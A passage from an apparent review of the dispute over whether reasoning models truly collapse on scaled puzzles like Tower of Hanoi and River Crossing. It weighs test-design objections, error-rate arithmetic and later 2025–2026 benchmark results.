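Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the collapse came largely from the design of the tests. He credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a later admission that the reply was meant as satire, but adds that the reply identified real problems.

The clearest error was in River Crossing. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the test counted every answer at those sizes as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticised these unsolvable cases. The unsolvable cases don't explain all the failures, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with just three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

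The objection about output limits is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks needs roughly 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000. Most models collapsed before nine disks, where the list needs only a few thousand tokens. The first version of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks, on the assumption that models write out the full list of moves again at every step. After readers corrected this, Lawsen argued instead that models stop early by choice, citing outputs in which they wrote that they would stop to keep the answer short.

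Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked. He ran only a few trials, and the program is a textbook example that models could have memorised. Shojaee and colleagues had tested a different skill, carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake, so the two results are compatible.

A small, constant error rate per move could by itself produce a sharp collapse in accuracy. If a model gets each move right 99.5% of the time, the formula μⁿ gives an accuracy of 86% for five disks (31 moves), 28% for eight (255 moves) and 0.6% for ten (1,023 moves). The number of moves about doubles with each added disk, so accuracy drops steeply even without any special limit on reasoning. However, a constant error rate doesn't explain all the data. It would be the same for any number of disks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100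 correct moves with ten disks and went wrong within 50 with 12.

The dispute also shows why difficulty is hard to measure in models whose training data is unknown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed on the 11-move River Crossing. Lawsen points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard each move is to find. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data contained fewer River Crossing puzzles. A researcher who trains a small network from scratch can choose how many examples of each puzzle to include.

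Later models did better on some of the puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on nine tasks. Average pass rates for the Tower of Hanoi were moderate to high, but River Crossing and Checker Jumping were still difficult. Sudoku was especially hard, and only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved any, all at the easiest level.

Sudden drops in accuracy are still common, but a drop in effort does not consistently precede them. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 kinds of puzzle at four levels of difficulty. In both the number puzzle Keen and the domino puzzle Dominosa, GPT-5 solved all 15 puzzles on the lower three levels and none of the five on the hardest. At the hardest level, its average output rose from about 14,000 to 40,000 tokens in Keen but fell from about 40,000 to 22,000 in Dominosa.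 In Solo, a version of Sudoku, GPT-5 solved every "normal" puzzle and four of the five "hard" ones, but none of the "easy" ones, on which it wrote only about 800 tokens.

The size at which models fail also shifts quickly from one generation to the next. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) covers 20 kinds of logic puzzle, and models released before late 2024 solved almost none of them. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 6.0% and its successor, Opus 4.6, solved 27.3%. Opus 4.6 was also among the models that solved no Sudoku-Extreme puzzles in April 2026. Six months later, Opus 5.5 solved more than half.
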